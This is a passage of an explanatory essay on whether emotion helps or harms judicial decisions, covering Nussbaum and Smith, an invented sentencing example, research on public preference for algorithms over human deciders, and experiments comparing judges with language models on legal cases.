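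Nussbaum adapted this spectator for judges in *Poetic Justice* (1995). Her model is the reader of a realistic novel, who cares what happens to the characters but has nothing to gain from the outcome. This reader learns how a life looks to the person living it. Nussbaum still expects judges to heed statutes and precedents, and she excludes feelings that depend on false beliefs or on the judge's own interests. In an earlier essay, *Equity and Mercy* (1993), she applied the idea to punishment. After finding a defendant guilty, a merciful judge looks at the history that led to the crime and leans toward a lighter sentence. She took this partly from Seneca, who condemned anger but wrote a treatise in favor of mercy.

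One worry is that novels make us care about the characters their authors chose to describe. Daniel Batson and colleagues (1995) tested something similar by telling volunteers about Sheri, a seriously ill girl on a waiting list for treatment, behind children with stronger claims. About a third of the volunteers asked to stay objective moved her up the list, compared with about three quarters of those asked to imagine her feelings. Compassion was an integral emotion in this case and Sheri's suffering was real, but the result was still unfair to the children whose stories nobody had told. Smith's spectator would have had to imagine those children too, which most of the volunteers evidently did not do.

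### Two defendants

A made-up case shows how pity can help a judge and how it can mislead one. Customs officers catch a woman of 22 carrying cocaine through an airport. Her file records the weight of the drugs and no earlier convictions, and the usual sentence is 36 months. At the hearing she seems terrified of a man in the public seats. The judge feels sorry for her, asks about him, and learns that he has beaten her for two years and threatened her younger brother. Many legal systems treat coercion as a reason to reduce a sentence, so suppose the right sentence here is 24 months.

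The next defendant is a student who carried the same amount for money. He went to the judge's old school, cries easily, and looks like the judge's son. The judge pities him as well, and vaguely feels that he is "not the type" for prison. Nothing in his case distinguishes him from other paid couriers, so the right sentence is 36 months. Aristotle wrote in the *Rhetoric* that we pity people who resemble us in age, character and social position.

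Both feelings are integral, so we can't use that label to decide whether to trust them. A better check is to imagine changing the details one at a time. The coercion would still justify a shorter sentence if the woman had a different face and accent, but the judge's pity for the student would have no basis if the student had a different face and school.

Suppose that a judge who feels pity goes a little too far, while a colleague who feels none never asks the woman about the man:

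| Defendant | Right sentence (months) | Judge who feels pity | Judge who feels none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coerced woman | 24 | 20 | 36 |
| Student | 36 | 28 | 36 |

The first judge's squared errors are 16 and 64, and the second's are 144 and 0. If a share *p* of the defendants who arouse pity are like the woman and the rest are like the student, the mean squared errors are

judge who feels pity: 16*p* + 64(1 − *p*)

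judge who feels none: 144*p*

These are equal when *p* is one third. If more than a third of pitiable defendants have a good claim to leniency, the judge who feels pity is more accurate overall. She is also less fair to paid couriers who don't remind her of her son, because they serve 36 months while the student serves 28. The numbers are invented, but real courts also face the question of how often pity points to something relevant, and nobody can answer it just by reflecting on the nature of emotion.

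### Could a machine have the facts without the pity?

The unfeeling judge does badly in this example only because he misses the coercion. A court could fix that by asking every defendant about threats and giving the answers to an algorithm. The algorithm would then shorten the sentence of anyone who had been coerced, including defendants no judge would warm to. It would give the student no special treatment, so it would get both sentences right. This is a good reply to anyone who values emotion only as a source of information.

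It works less well for facts that nobody thought to ask about, as Aristotle said of general laws. A language model has an advantage over a fixed formula because it can process a plea that its developers never anticipated. In some experiments, though, how sympathetic a party was did not affect the models' decisions.

Somebody must also decide how much a fact should count. Maroney quotes the columnist David Brooks, who wrote that without emotions judges "don't know how much anything is worth." But a machine can learn from past sentencing decisions how much weight human judges gave to coercion, though it may also learn their bias in favor of students like this one.

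Some defenders of mercy think the reply misses the point. If 24 months is the right sentence for the coerced woman, then giving it to her is justice. Mercy, in the stricter sense, means that someone entitled to punish decides to hold back. On this view, the decision has to belong to a person who can explain it to the victim and take the blame if the offender does it again. An algorithm can output a shorter sentence, but it can't be held responsible for it.

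This argument requires a responsible person, though not necessarily an emotional one. The legislators who adopted the algorithm could answer for its results, as they do for mandatory sentences. Human judges are also less answerable than the argument suggests, since defendants generally cannot sue them over a sentence, and juries in many countries give no reasons. A hybrid procedure would also satisfy the requirement if the human really made the decision. Mercy in the strict sense is hard to reconcile with impartiality, because nobody has a right to it and similar offenders may get different amounts.

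In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy the people who judge should be open to judgment under the same system. A juror who convicts someone of theft could one day be on trial for theft, but a machine never could. They think this difference would matter even if machines decided as accurately as people. An article on Wired-Gov similarly warns that treating judges as data processors may deny the humanity of everyone who comes before them.

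The roles are often less reversible than this implies. A judge who spent thirty years as a barrister can be prosecuted like anyone else, but she is very unlikely to find herself carrying cocaine for a violent boyfriend. Role reversibility also does nothing to improve decisions, since the football fans on the Louisiana bench were as open to judgment as their neighbors. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can accept both points, because their argument concerns equality between citizens. But anyone who adopts it has to say how many extra wrong sentences they would accept for the sake of that equality.

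Nathalie Smuha applies Nussbaum's ideal to the tools judges use. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI* (2026), good judges rely partly on emotion and imagination to understand a case and to treat the parties as individuals. Older AI systems seem to work against this. Smuha thinks that generative AI, which produces text and can imitate some human qualities, might either help or hinder judges in doing this, depending on how courts design and use it. She suggests "frictional" design, among other things, which presumably means adding some resistance so that judges keep thinking for themselves. In the example, a language model might make up for what the unfeeling judge lacked, without replacing him, by prompting him to ask about the man in the public seats.

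### The public debate in 2026

Jonathan Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, made the case for human judges in the *Daily Telegraph* in June 2026. Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* reports that he welcomes AI for managing the documents in large fraud trials. But he says it lacks "an ability to empathise with human beings", and that in judging, "impression as well as moral and emotional response are important." He also predicts that losing parties will be less willing to accept a machine's decision.

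Zoe McCallum's debate speech for the other side, which Inforrm published in November, is mainly about incidental influences such as hunger, which Sumption does not defend. He defends moral and emotional responses to the case, but does not say how a judge can tell a good impression from a bad one. The student's judge, for example, had the impression that he was not the type for prison. The two arguments are therefore largely compatible, and someone could accept both by wanting judges who respond to the parties but not to their own hunger.

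Downes, who was uncomfortable with judgment by machine, asked why that discomfort isn't "just yet another example of human bias." The discomfort deserves the same scrutiny as a judge's anger. If it comes from a belief that machines miss relevant details, researchers can check whether they do. But better software will not remove discomfort that comes from believing citizens should answer only to one another.

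Judges who favor some use of AI have mostly started with cases in which compassion matters little. Janes (2026) reports in *High Court Judge Says AI Could Be Used In Simple Cases* that Joanna Smith, a High Court judge in London, said there was "definitely scope" for AI to decide simple matters such as parking disputes. *Routine judicial decision-making "will be informed or directed by machines"* (Local Government Lawyer) reports that Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls, predicted in April that dedicated programs would decide many routine cases "as reliably as human judges". In *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary), Vos suggests that injured people might prefer to have an AI calculate their compensation on well-established principles rather than wait two years for a judge to reach much the same figure, especially if they could still appeal to a human.

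Such an appeal would leave room for equity in the occasional case that turns out not to be routine, such as that of a driver who parked illegally because her passenger was having a heart attack. But it would help only drivers who knew they could appeal and had the energy to do it. A judge hearing the case in the first place might have asked her why she stopped.

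## Do people prefer an algorithm when they distrust human feelings?

Jonathan Sumption predicted that losing parties would be less willing to accept a decision from a machine. Psychologists and economists have run hundreds of experiments on whether people prefer a human's judgment or an algorithm's, and the results seem to conflict. In some, people showed algorithm aversion, preferring the human even when the algorithm did at least as well. In others, they showed algorithm appreciation, preferring the algorithm's judgment or giving it more weight. Very few experiments tested whether people turn to algorithms because they distrust human feelings, so most of the evidence on that question is indirect.

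### Two founding experiments

A driver who leaves her usual route to avoid traffic and still arrives late will probably shrug it off, but she might stop using her satnav if it made the same mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) used a similar example in *Algorithm Aversion* to explain their idea that people forgive errors more readily in humans than in machines. Earlier writers had suggested many other reasons people resist algorithms, such as a belief that algorithms are dehumanizing or can't learn from experience, but had mostly relied on anecdotes.

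In the first of their five experiments, 361 volunteers played a business school admissions officer. They used past students' real applications, which included details such as test scores and work experience, to predict how each student had ranked among classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information. One group first watched the model make 15 predictions and saw how each turned out. A second group made 15 predictions of their own and saw the results, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would count in ten further rounds, which paid $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the student's actual rank.

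The model beat the humans in all five experiments. But volunteers who had seen it make predictions were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. This was also true when the alternative was a stranger's predictions, so vanity can't fully explain it.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that this work shows something narrower than a general dislike of algorithms, although many later writers have cited it as evidence of one. Volunteers in the control groups, who had not seen the model make any mistakes, chose it more often than they chose the human.

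For their own first experiment, Logg and her co-authors asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, gave them a piece of advice (163 pounds), and let them guess again. Half the participants read that 163 was the average guess of people in an earlier study. The other half read that an algorithm had calculated it from those guesses. Both descriptions were true, because taking an average is a very simple algorithm, and everyone received equally good advice. The measure was

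weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

The scale runs from 0 for ignoring the advice to 1 for adopting it completely. People who thought the advice came from an algorithm averaged 0.45, compared with 0.30 for those who thought it came from other people. The same preference appeared when participants predicted the chart positions of pop songs, and even when they guessed how attractive one stranger would find another. When Logg and colleagues asked researchers in the field to predict the result of the attraction experiment, the researchers expected the opposite.

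National security professionals who regularly make forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Judges might do the same in a hybrid procedure, where they decide how much to rely on the algorithm.

### Why do the measures disagree?

The volunteers in the admissions experiment made an all-or-nothing choice, while those in the weight experiment adjusted a guess. Suppose a woman in the weight experiment first guesses 143 pounds and then relies on the advice as much as the average participant did. She moves to 152 if she thinks the advice came from an algorithm and to 149 if she thinks it came from people, so she seems to appreciate algorithms. But even with the algorithm's advice, her own guess still counts for 55% of her final answer. If she had to stake a bonus on either the algorithm's number or her own, she might well pick her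 own and seem averse to algorithms.

People generally trust their own judgment too much. When they get advice from one randomly chosen person, averaging it equally with their own estimate (a weight of 0.5) is usually most accurate, but they move only 30% to 35% of the way toward the advice. An experiment that compares an algorithm with the participant's own judgment therefore measures this overconfidence along with any feelings about algorithms. Comparing an algorithm with another person avoids this problem.

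Other researchers ask people to rate a decision-maker, for example on how fair or trustworthy it seems. These ratings have no consequences for the people who give them and can differ from what they actually do. Someone may rate a computer as the fairer judge and still ask for the human, hoping to persuade her.

In both founding experiments, participants used a tool to make forecasts. The questions had right answers, and a bad forecast cost them a few dollars at most. A defendant is in a different position because someone else uses the tool on him, and he may not believe his case has one right answer. A person could happily take an algorithm's advice about pop songs and still object to being sentenced by one.

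### What do the pooled results show?

Two large meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, appeared in 2025. Both report Cohen's *d*, which here is the difference between the average response to AI and the average response to a human, divided by the standard deviation of the responses. A positive *d* means people prefer AI.

In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They argue that people consider whether AI is more capable than a human at the task and whether the task requires treating them as individuals. People preferred AI when they thought it was more capable and saw no need for personal treatment (*d* = 0.27). Otherwise they preferred humans (*d* = −0.50). If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen response to AI would be more favorable than a randomly chosen response to a human about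 58% of the time in the first case and 36% in the second.

MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) illustrates this with skin cancer. Patients often prefer a human doctor even when an AI system identifies the disease more accurately from images, because they feel medical decisions require understanding their own circumstances. The same people may readily use AI to forecast stock prices.

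This account is partly unsurprising, since people prefer whoever they think does the job better. Cases in which people think AI is more capable but also want personal treatment are more informative. In the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, the average for these cases is −0.43 when eight outliers are left out, about as negative as the averages for tasks at which people think AI is worse. Convincing people that an algorithm is more accurate or more impartial may therefore not be enough to make them want it.

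In the supplement, thirteen coders rated 93 decision contexts on how far they involved human emotions. These ratings, combined with ratings of AI's capability or of how much logical reasoning the task required, did not significantly predict when people would prefer AI. But the coders rated the emotion in the task, not in the person deciding, and a judge may be furious about something else while hearing a parking case that involves little emotion.

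Individual studies vary widely around these averages. Even where conditions favor AI, four out of five new studies should find effects between −0.14 and 0.67, so some would find that people prefer the human. The newest articles in the supplement's list date from 2022, when few participants would have used a modern language model.

In *Not all AI is created equal*, Zehnle and colleagues (2025) analyzed 440 results on how consumers respond to AI, drawn from 76,142 people over two decades. The average effect was −0.21, a mild aversion. The aversion had shrunk almost to zero in the most recent years, particularly for judgments of AI's competence, and it was smaller in more realistic studies. Zehnle and colleagues suggest that resistance to AI often results from how researchers study it.

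An overall average also depends on which tasks the researchers chose. Suppose 38% of studies covered the kind of task for which Qin and colleagues found appreciation, and the rest covered other tasks. If every study counted equally, the average would be about −0.21. Adding more studies of stock forecasts would raise that average even if people's preferences stayed the same.

The meta-analyses disagree about robots. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for robots than for algorithms without a body, whereas Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded most negatively to robots. Courts are unlikely to need a robot, but the disagreement is a reason not to rely too heavily on either set of averages. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments since 2020, finds that neither aversion nor appreciation adequately describes how people respond to AI. People may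 ignore useful AI because it is opaque or because they distrust the institution behind it, and they may also rely too much on AI that works badly.

### When people expect the human to be biased

People who expect prejudice have a reason to want to be treated less personally, because personal treatment leaves room for prejudice. Experiments from 2022 tested whether such people prefer AI.

In the first study, 119 online volunteers imagined applying to two companies. An experienced human resources manager would decide whether to hire them at one, and an AI program would decide at the other. On average, they expected the AI to be more impartial, rating it 4.2 on a scale from −10 (the human would be more impartial) to +10 (the AI would be). Yet 77% wanted the manager to decide. They thought a human would give them a better chance of getting the job, and one complained that a machine would not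 take their charm into account. Of those who chose the AI, 93% said they did so because it would be less biased.

Next, 369 people chose between a human they knew was biased and an AI that ignored demographic characteristics, in scenarios covering hiring, layoffs, university admission and loans. The share who chose the AI was 37% when the human favored people like them, 81% when the human was biased against people like them, and 63% when they didn't know the direction of the bias.

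People who choose a friendly human, or avoid a hostile one, may simply be acting in their own interest. The 63% had no obvious advantage to gain, so their choice is better evidence that people value impartiality. But some of them may just have disliked the risk that a stranger would be prejudiced against them.

A vaguer threat had a weaker effect. In the third experiment, 318 people imagined being a retail manager who was applying for a new job. Some imagined that their profession respected them, and others that it looked down on them. In the respected group, 19% wanted an AI interviewer, compared with 41% in the other group. The difference was large, but most people who expected to be looked down on still chose the human.

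All of these decisions were hypothetical. In the admissions scenario, participants were told that the program had no demographic preferences and would judge them only on their academic qualifications, a guarantee that real applicants don't have. The scenario therefore assumed the most disputed premise in the argument for algorithms, that the algorithm has no flaw as bad as the human's.

Bigman, Yam and colleagues (2021), in *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making*, found a similar shift in medicine during the COVID-19 pandemic. In four studies with 2,819 people in the United States and Singapore, emphasizing inequality in medical outcomes made people more favorable to letting an algorithm make triage decisions, which determine who gets treatment first. This increase doesn't necessarily mean that most people preferred the algorithm.

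Bigman and his co-authors suggest emphasizing inequality to win acceptance for AI in healthcare. They believe algorithms are less likely than doctors to make biased decisions. But the same message would presumably help win acceptance for a biased algorithm too, since it is about human faults. Chatziathanasiou had the same worry about the story of the hungry judges.

### Choosing an algorithm without fearing bias

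Chugunova and Luhan (2022), in *Ruled by robots*, offered people a real choice with money at stake. Participants earned tokens through tasks that represented luck (winning a coin toss), effort (counting zeros in a grid) and talent (solving a puzzle from an intelligence test). The researchers then paired participants and asked each whether a human or an algorithm should redistribute the pair's tokens. If the two disagreed, chance determined whose choice counted.

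No redistribution is objectively correct here. One person may want equal shares, another may think people should keep whatever they earn, and a third may think they should share only what came from luck. Chugunova and Luhan asked 506 people in the UK and Germany what would be fair in each situation, then set the algorithm's probabilities to match their answers. For instance, if one player had earned 100 tokens from effort and the other none, the algorithm left the tokens alone 76% of the time and split them equally 22% of the time. Very occasionally, it gave them all to the player who had earned nothing.

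Participants chose the algorithm in 63.3% of cases when the human would know only what each player had earned. To make bias possible, the researchers had everyone, including the human deciders, say whether they preferred a painting by Paul Klee or one by Wassily Kandinsky. In some sessions they revealed the answers, because people may favor those who share even a trivial preference. Participants in those sessions chose the algorithm at almost the same rate, 63.9%. The rate was 63.4% among people who shared the human's taste when their partner did not, and 64.6% among people who did not share it when their partner did.

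Fear of bias therefore doesn't explain why most of these participants wanted the algorithm. But taste in paintings is a weak basis for prejudice, so we can learn little from the experiment about people who expect racism or open hostility. Participants were less likely to choose the algorithm if they had earned more than their partner through effort or talent, perhaps because they hoped a human would see that they deserved more.

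People were slightly less satisfied with the algorithm's decisions than with a human's, although they judged the two equally fair. The difference in satisfaction remained after Chugunova and Luhan controlled for the decision itself. According to the 2024 version of *Ruled by robots*, participants tolerated decisions that departed from their own ideals as long as some principle could explain them, but reacted very badly to decisions that fitted no principle, which the algorithm was more likely to make.

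The algorithm was also noisy. Two runs on the 100-to-nothing case would give the same result only about 63% of the time (0.76² + 0.22² ≈ 0.63). Participants knew that it would apply "decision patterns" from a survey, but not that it worked partly by chance, so anyone who chose it expecting consistent decisions would have been mistaken.

A field experiment described by Chugunova and Luhan offers some support for the idea that people can welcome an impersonal decider. In a warehouse of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, either a computer terminal or a human manager gave workers lists of items to collect. Those who got their lists from the computer thought the process fairer and worked almost 20% more efficiently. However, telling workers which items to collect is much less personal than assigning blame. In experiments by Gogoll and Uhl (2018), which Chugunova and Luhan also discuss, people preferred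 a human for decisions that affected others and punished participants who had chosen an algorithm.

### Compared with what?

Most of these experiments compare an algorithm with one person using their own judgment. Institutions have other options, and Johnson and Zhang (2025), in *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, compared several of them. They surveyed a nationally representative sample of 4,378 American parents about a school district that could not afford a tutor for every student who needed one. The district was considering an algorithm that predicted which students would have to repeat ninth grade. Each parent compared it with one other method:

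| Other method | Parents who thought the algorithm was fairer |
|---|---|
| Parents request a tutor | 54% |
| School counselors decide | 56% |
| Simple rule | 61% |
| Weighted lottery | 81% |

The lottery result fits poorly with the theory that people want a decision-maker without feelings. A lottery has no moods, favorites or grudges, yet parents liked it least. Many explained that it might assign a tutor to a student who did not need one, whereas they expected the algorithm to find the students who did.

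Parents disagreed most about the methods that relied on personal knowledge. Among those with a college degree, 70% thought the algorithm was fairer than parents' requests, compared with 40% of those who had not gone beyond high school. The figure was 62% among liberals and 32% among conservatives. The difference by education was the reverse of what Johnson and Zhang had expected. They thought less educated parents would favor the algorithm, since research shows that schools respond more readily to advantaged families.

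The parents then read that the algorithm lacked grades and test scores from students' previous districts, so it wrongly rated students who moved a lot as low-need. These students often came from poorer families. Most parents who had considered the algorithm fairer now opposed using it, even though feelings had played no part in its mistake. Opposition was strongest among parents with low incomes or less education.

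The German science news service idw reports a similar divide over welfare benefits. Participants chose between waiting longer for a human official and getting a faster AI-supported decision with a higher risk of error. Welfare recipients rejected the AI significantly more often than non-recipients. Non-recipients overestimated how willing recipients would be to trust it, even when they could earn money by guessing correctly.

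These results complicate what the hiring and admissions experiments seem to imply, that people with the most reason to fear human prejudice will favor algorithms most. Participants in those experiments imagined a biased human and an unbiased program. In real life, people who have been treated badly by a school or welfare office may expect its software to be no better.

In *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025) presented ten scenarios, most of them involving serious risks, to representative samples in six countries. A strong majority in every country preferred a human to an algorithm. Briefly describing the data behind the algorithm reduced that majority by 11 percentage points, while briefly describing the human's expertise increased it by 3. Experience seemed to matter more. Among people who had had good experiences with algorithms, most of those given information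 about the algorithm preferred it to the human.

A 2026 study in the journal *AI and Society* also found that people preferred almost any alternative to algorithmic allocation, nearly the opposite of what the American parents said. By contrast, Bambauer and Risch (2022) found in *Worse Than Human?* that consumers often chose an algorithm for decisions about their own welfare, especially when it offered an advantage over the human. Their scenarios varied whether one decider was more accurate, faster or cheaper than the other.

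The table sets the main experiments side by side:

| Experiment | Human alternative | Stakes | Did people hear about human bias? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues | Own or a stranger's forecasts | Small bonus | No | Less likely to choose the algorithm after seeing it perform |
| Logg and colleagues | Advice from other people | Small bonus | No | More weight on the algorithm's advice |
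| Job application, 2022 | Human resources manager | Imagined job | No | 23% chose the AI |
| Hiring, layoffs, admissions and loans, 2022 | Official biased against them | Imagined job, place or loan | Yes, explicitly | 81% chose the AI |
| Bigman and colleagues | Human triage decisions | Medical treatment | Yes, through unequal outcomes | Support for the algorithm rose |
| Chugunova and Luhan | Anonymous person | Small real payment | Only a hint, in some sessions | 63% to 64% chose the algorithm |
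| Johnson and Zhang | School counselors | Imagined tutoring | No | 56% thought the algorithm was fairer |
| Kaiser and colleagues | Human decision-makers | Mostly serious imagined risks | No | Strong majority for the human |

Telling people that the human is biased against them pushes them toward the algorithm. The best evidence is from comparisons within a single set of experiments, such as the rise from 37% to 81%, because only the human's bias changed. Differences between rows are harder to interpret. With little or no mention of bias, 63% wanted an algorithm to divide tokens but only 23% wanted one to judge their job application. The stakes, the participants and the description of the algorithm all differed. Qin and colleagues' framework suggests another reason for the gap, since applicants want someone to appreciate their individual qualities, whereas tokens are interchangeable.

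### Is the objection to prejudice or to emotion?

In nearly all the experiments that gave people a reason to distrust humans, the reason was prejudice, which doesn't require strong emotion. An admissions officer may calmly favor applicants of a certain class or race, and unequal medical outcomes can persist in a hospital where nobody is upset.

Corruption is another reason to prefer a machine, and it too has little to do with emotion. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) discuss the Albanian government's claim to have appointed an AI agent as its minister for public procurement, as part of its anti-corruption reforms. They think this reflects a public belief that powerful humans have relationships and interests that may compromise their work, and that AI does not. Albanians can hold that belief without thinking their ministers are too emotional,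 since a minister can take a bribe calmly.

The closest evidence on emotion comes from *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026). Researchers at University College Dublin asked 100 people whether a typical person or a typical AI makes decisions largely through feeling (1) or reason (9). The average was 8.35 for AI and 4.33 for a person. Participants saw a sharp contrast, but they placed humans only slightly on the feeling side of the midpoint. A second survey that let participants say a decider used both reason and feeling showed the same contrast.

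The researchers then had 626 people play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Every participant received an offer of 10 cents out of a dollar. When they thought the offer came from an AI, 49% accepted, compared with 37% when they thought it came from a human.

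The Dublin researchers attribute the difference in acceptance to people reasoning more coolly when they believe they are dealing with a reasoner. Participants' beliefs about the proposer statistically accounted for this difference, but the researchers asked about those beliefs after the decision, so participants may have adjusted them to fit what they had done. The researchers also acknowledge that people may expect less fairness from an AI, or see no hostile intent that they would want to punish. This seems at least as plausible, since a stingy offer is an insult when it comes from a person but may just be a bad offer when it comes from a program.

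Nobody in this game chose between a human and an AI, so it doesn't show that people want AI because it lacks emotion. It suggests that they may accept worse treatment from an AI, contrary to what Sumption expected of losing parties. A court might welcome that, but a party who accepts a wrong decision because it came from a machine is no better off. People can also be less generous to a machine that seems emotionless. In another ultimatum experiment, they offered more money to computer agents that expressed emotion than to agents that did not.

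A researcher could test this preference directly by describing two judges who differ only in their feelings. One might be grieving for a parent and the other calm, but both would have the same record of treating all groups alike. If more people chose an algorithm over the grieving judge than over the calm one, the judge's emotion would explain the difference. A separate comparison could keep the judge calm and vary the prejudice. The study could also include anger at the crime and pity for the defendant, because people may object only to feelings unrelated to the case.

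In the 2022 experiments, 63% of people who faced a bias in an unknown direction chose the AI. People might respond similarly to a judge's incidental mood, because a grieving judge could be either harsher or gentler than usual. Integral emotions are easier to predict. A defendant with a moving story can expect pity and so has a reason to want a human judge, while one whose crime disgusts people can expect anger and has a reason to want the AI.

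If courts let defendants choose, their choices would therefore partly reflect who expected to gain from the judge's feelings, whether or not those feelings were justified. In the earlier example of two drug couriers, the coerced woman and the student who looked like the judge's son would both be wise to choose the judge, although only the woman had a good claim to a shorter sentence.

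## Are algorithms fairer than judges at sentencing and bail?

Holger Spamann, the Harvard law professor who rechecked the hot-weather findings, and Lars Klöhn, a law professor in Berlin, tested whether sympathy for a defendant changes how US federal judges rule. Other researchers later gave the same case to a language model, so we can compare how the judges and the model respond to a likeable defendant. Courts have also used risk scores, a much simpler kind of algorithm, for decades, and researchers have compared them with judges on real defendants.

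### A war-crimes appeal with two defendants

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had supplied ammunition, fuel and officers' salaries to an allied army in Bosnia that he knew was killing civilians, and a trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting the army's crimes. Both sides agreed that he had not directed his help specifically at those crimes. The judges had to decide only whether the law required such "specific direction" for a conviction.

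The judges didn't know that the researchers had randomly varied two things:

- **The defendant.** Ante Horvat, a Croat, deeply regretted the bloodshed and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission. Borislav Vuković, a Serb, led a political party and had told the trial court that he regretted just one thing about the war, that "too few of Serbia's enemies died."
- **The precedent.** Some judges received an earlier ruling that required specific direction, which favored the general. The others received one that rejected the requirement.

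The two men's characters are irrelevant to what aiding and abetting means. Remorse could properly affect the length of a sentence, but here the judges were deciding guilt. Spamann and Klöhn surveyed law professors, who predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant.

The precedent had no detectable effect, but judges upheld Vuković's conviction 45 percentage points more often than Horvat's. The individual decisions in Spamann and Klöhn's *Online Appendix* show that seven of the 17 judges assigned Horvat's case upheld his conviction (41%), so the rate for Vuković was about 86%. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent, the statute and policy, but not the defendant's character, apart from one passing reference to remorse.

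With so few judges, the size of the gap is very uncertain. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 15 to 75 percentage points. Some of the decisions are also doubtful. Of the ten judges who recorded a reversal for Horvat, two wrote reasons for upholding the conviction, so they probably entered the wrong decision. A third wrote only that there had not been enough time to form a judgment, and a fourth gave no reasons. Counting the first two as votes to uphold would raise the share of judges upholding Horvat's conviction to 53%, still well below the share for Vuković.

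It is also unclear whether the judges were responding to a feeling. Horvat was contrite, but he was also a Croat who had met with NATO to help enforce a no-fly zone against Serbian violations. A judge could have favored him out of pity, out of prejudice against Serbs, or because he seemed to be on the American side.

Larger experiments found much smaller gaps between the defendants. In *Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (2020), Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues gave the case to 299 judges from seven countries, including 29 Americans. The gap between the defendants was nine points (p = 0.06, just short of statistical significance), while the precedent had an effect of five or six points. The Americans made up about a tenth of the sample, so a 45-point gap among them would account for roughly half of the nine points. The gap among the other 270 judges was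 probably nearer five.

These judges also chose a prison sentence, and the instructions gave an example of 10, 25 or 40 years. Judges who saw a longer example tended to give longer sentences, and this effect was statistically clearer than the effect of sympathy. An example can influence a sentence without stirring any emotion, so an emotionless judge could make the same mistake.

### A language model hears the appeal

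In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The precedent strongly affected its decisions, but the defendant's character did not. Posner and Saran call it a "formalist judge", one that decides by the stated rule and precedent, without regard to sympathy or the wider consequences. They also asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and told it to consider sympathy. It sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

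Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, ran the experiment with 91 students at elite US law schools. The students also followed the precedent rather than their sympathies.

Posner and Saran argue that GPT-4o may be a worse judge than the professionals because it decided like the students, and few people think that students judge better than professionals. Norton and Rapoport quote a passage in which Posner and Saran describe the apparent weakness of human judges as a strength, because judges can depart from a rule that would produce a morally or socially bad outcome.

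The comparison with students is weaker than it looks. An experienced driver may check her mirrors less often than a learner and still drive better, but that doesn't make skipping them a good idea. Judges may be better than students at assessing witnesses or running a trial and still be worse at ignoring what a defendant thinks of his enemies. A judge who upholds Vuković's conviction and reverses Horvat's has defined the same crime in two ways. Judges may be good at showing mercy or correcting bad rules in other cases, but this isn't a good example of either.

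A better objection to the model is that it may have followed the precedent too readily. The ruling in Horvat's and Vuković's favor mentioned specific direction while explaining a different form of liability. Several judges dismissed the remark as dicta, comments that are unnecessary to a court's decision and that later courts may disregard. The ruling on the other side concerned a commander who had helped members of his own army. A careful lawyer could therefore follow either precedent or find a reason not to. GPT-4o's decisions changed with the precedent, but that doesn't prove it read the precedents better.

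Columbia Law School's blog published a summary of the study, drafted by the language model Claude and lightly edited by the study's authors. Claude suggested that such a model could be valuable where strict application of rules is desirable "and human emotion might cloud judgment". In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran added in brackets that they doubted that there were many such cases.

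### What does a "correct" decision measure?

The next experiment used a case in which the law gave a clearer answer. The case came from *Law Matters*, in which Klerman and Spamann (2022) asked 61 federal judges to decide a claim over a car accident. The judges had to work out whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed the claim, and in some versions the correct law capped the damages. Half the versions used a fixed rule, under which the law of the place of the accident applies. The other half used a looser standard, under which the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute applies. The versions also differed in which party was more sympathetic.

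In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran report that GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time.

The judges weren't guessing, although their 52% score was close to the 50% expected from tossing a coin between Kansas and Nebraska. Klerman and Spamann (2021) noted in the working paper *Law Matters* that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. If half the versions called for the cap, a judge who always ignored it would also score 50%.

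*Law Matters Less Than We Thought* (Spamann and Klerman, 2023) found that judges tilted toward plaintiffs in general, but not toward whichever party was more sympathetic. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that compassion for the injured caused the tilt. The judges may have thought that caps were unfair, or that injured people should usually be paid in full, and a calm judge can hold either view.

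| Experiment | Who decided | Effect of sympathy | Effect of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spamann and Klöhn, war crimes | 31 US federal judges | 45 points | None detected |
| Spamann and colleagues, war crimes | 299 judges in seven countries | 9 points | 5 to 6 points, possibly chance |
| Spamann and Klöhn, war crimes | 91 US law students | Little or none | Strong |
| Posner and Saran, war crimes | GPT-4o | None detected | Strong |
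| Klerman and Spamann, car accident | 61 US federal judges | None detected | Weak at best |
| Posner and Saran, car accident | GPT-5 | None, as every answer was correct | Complete |

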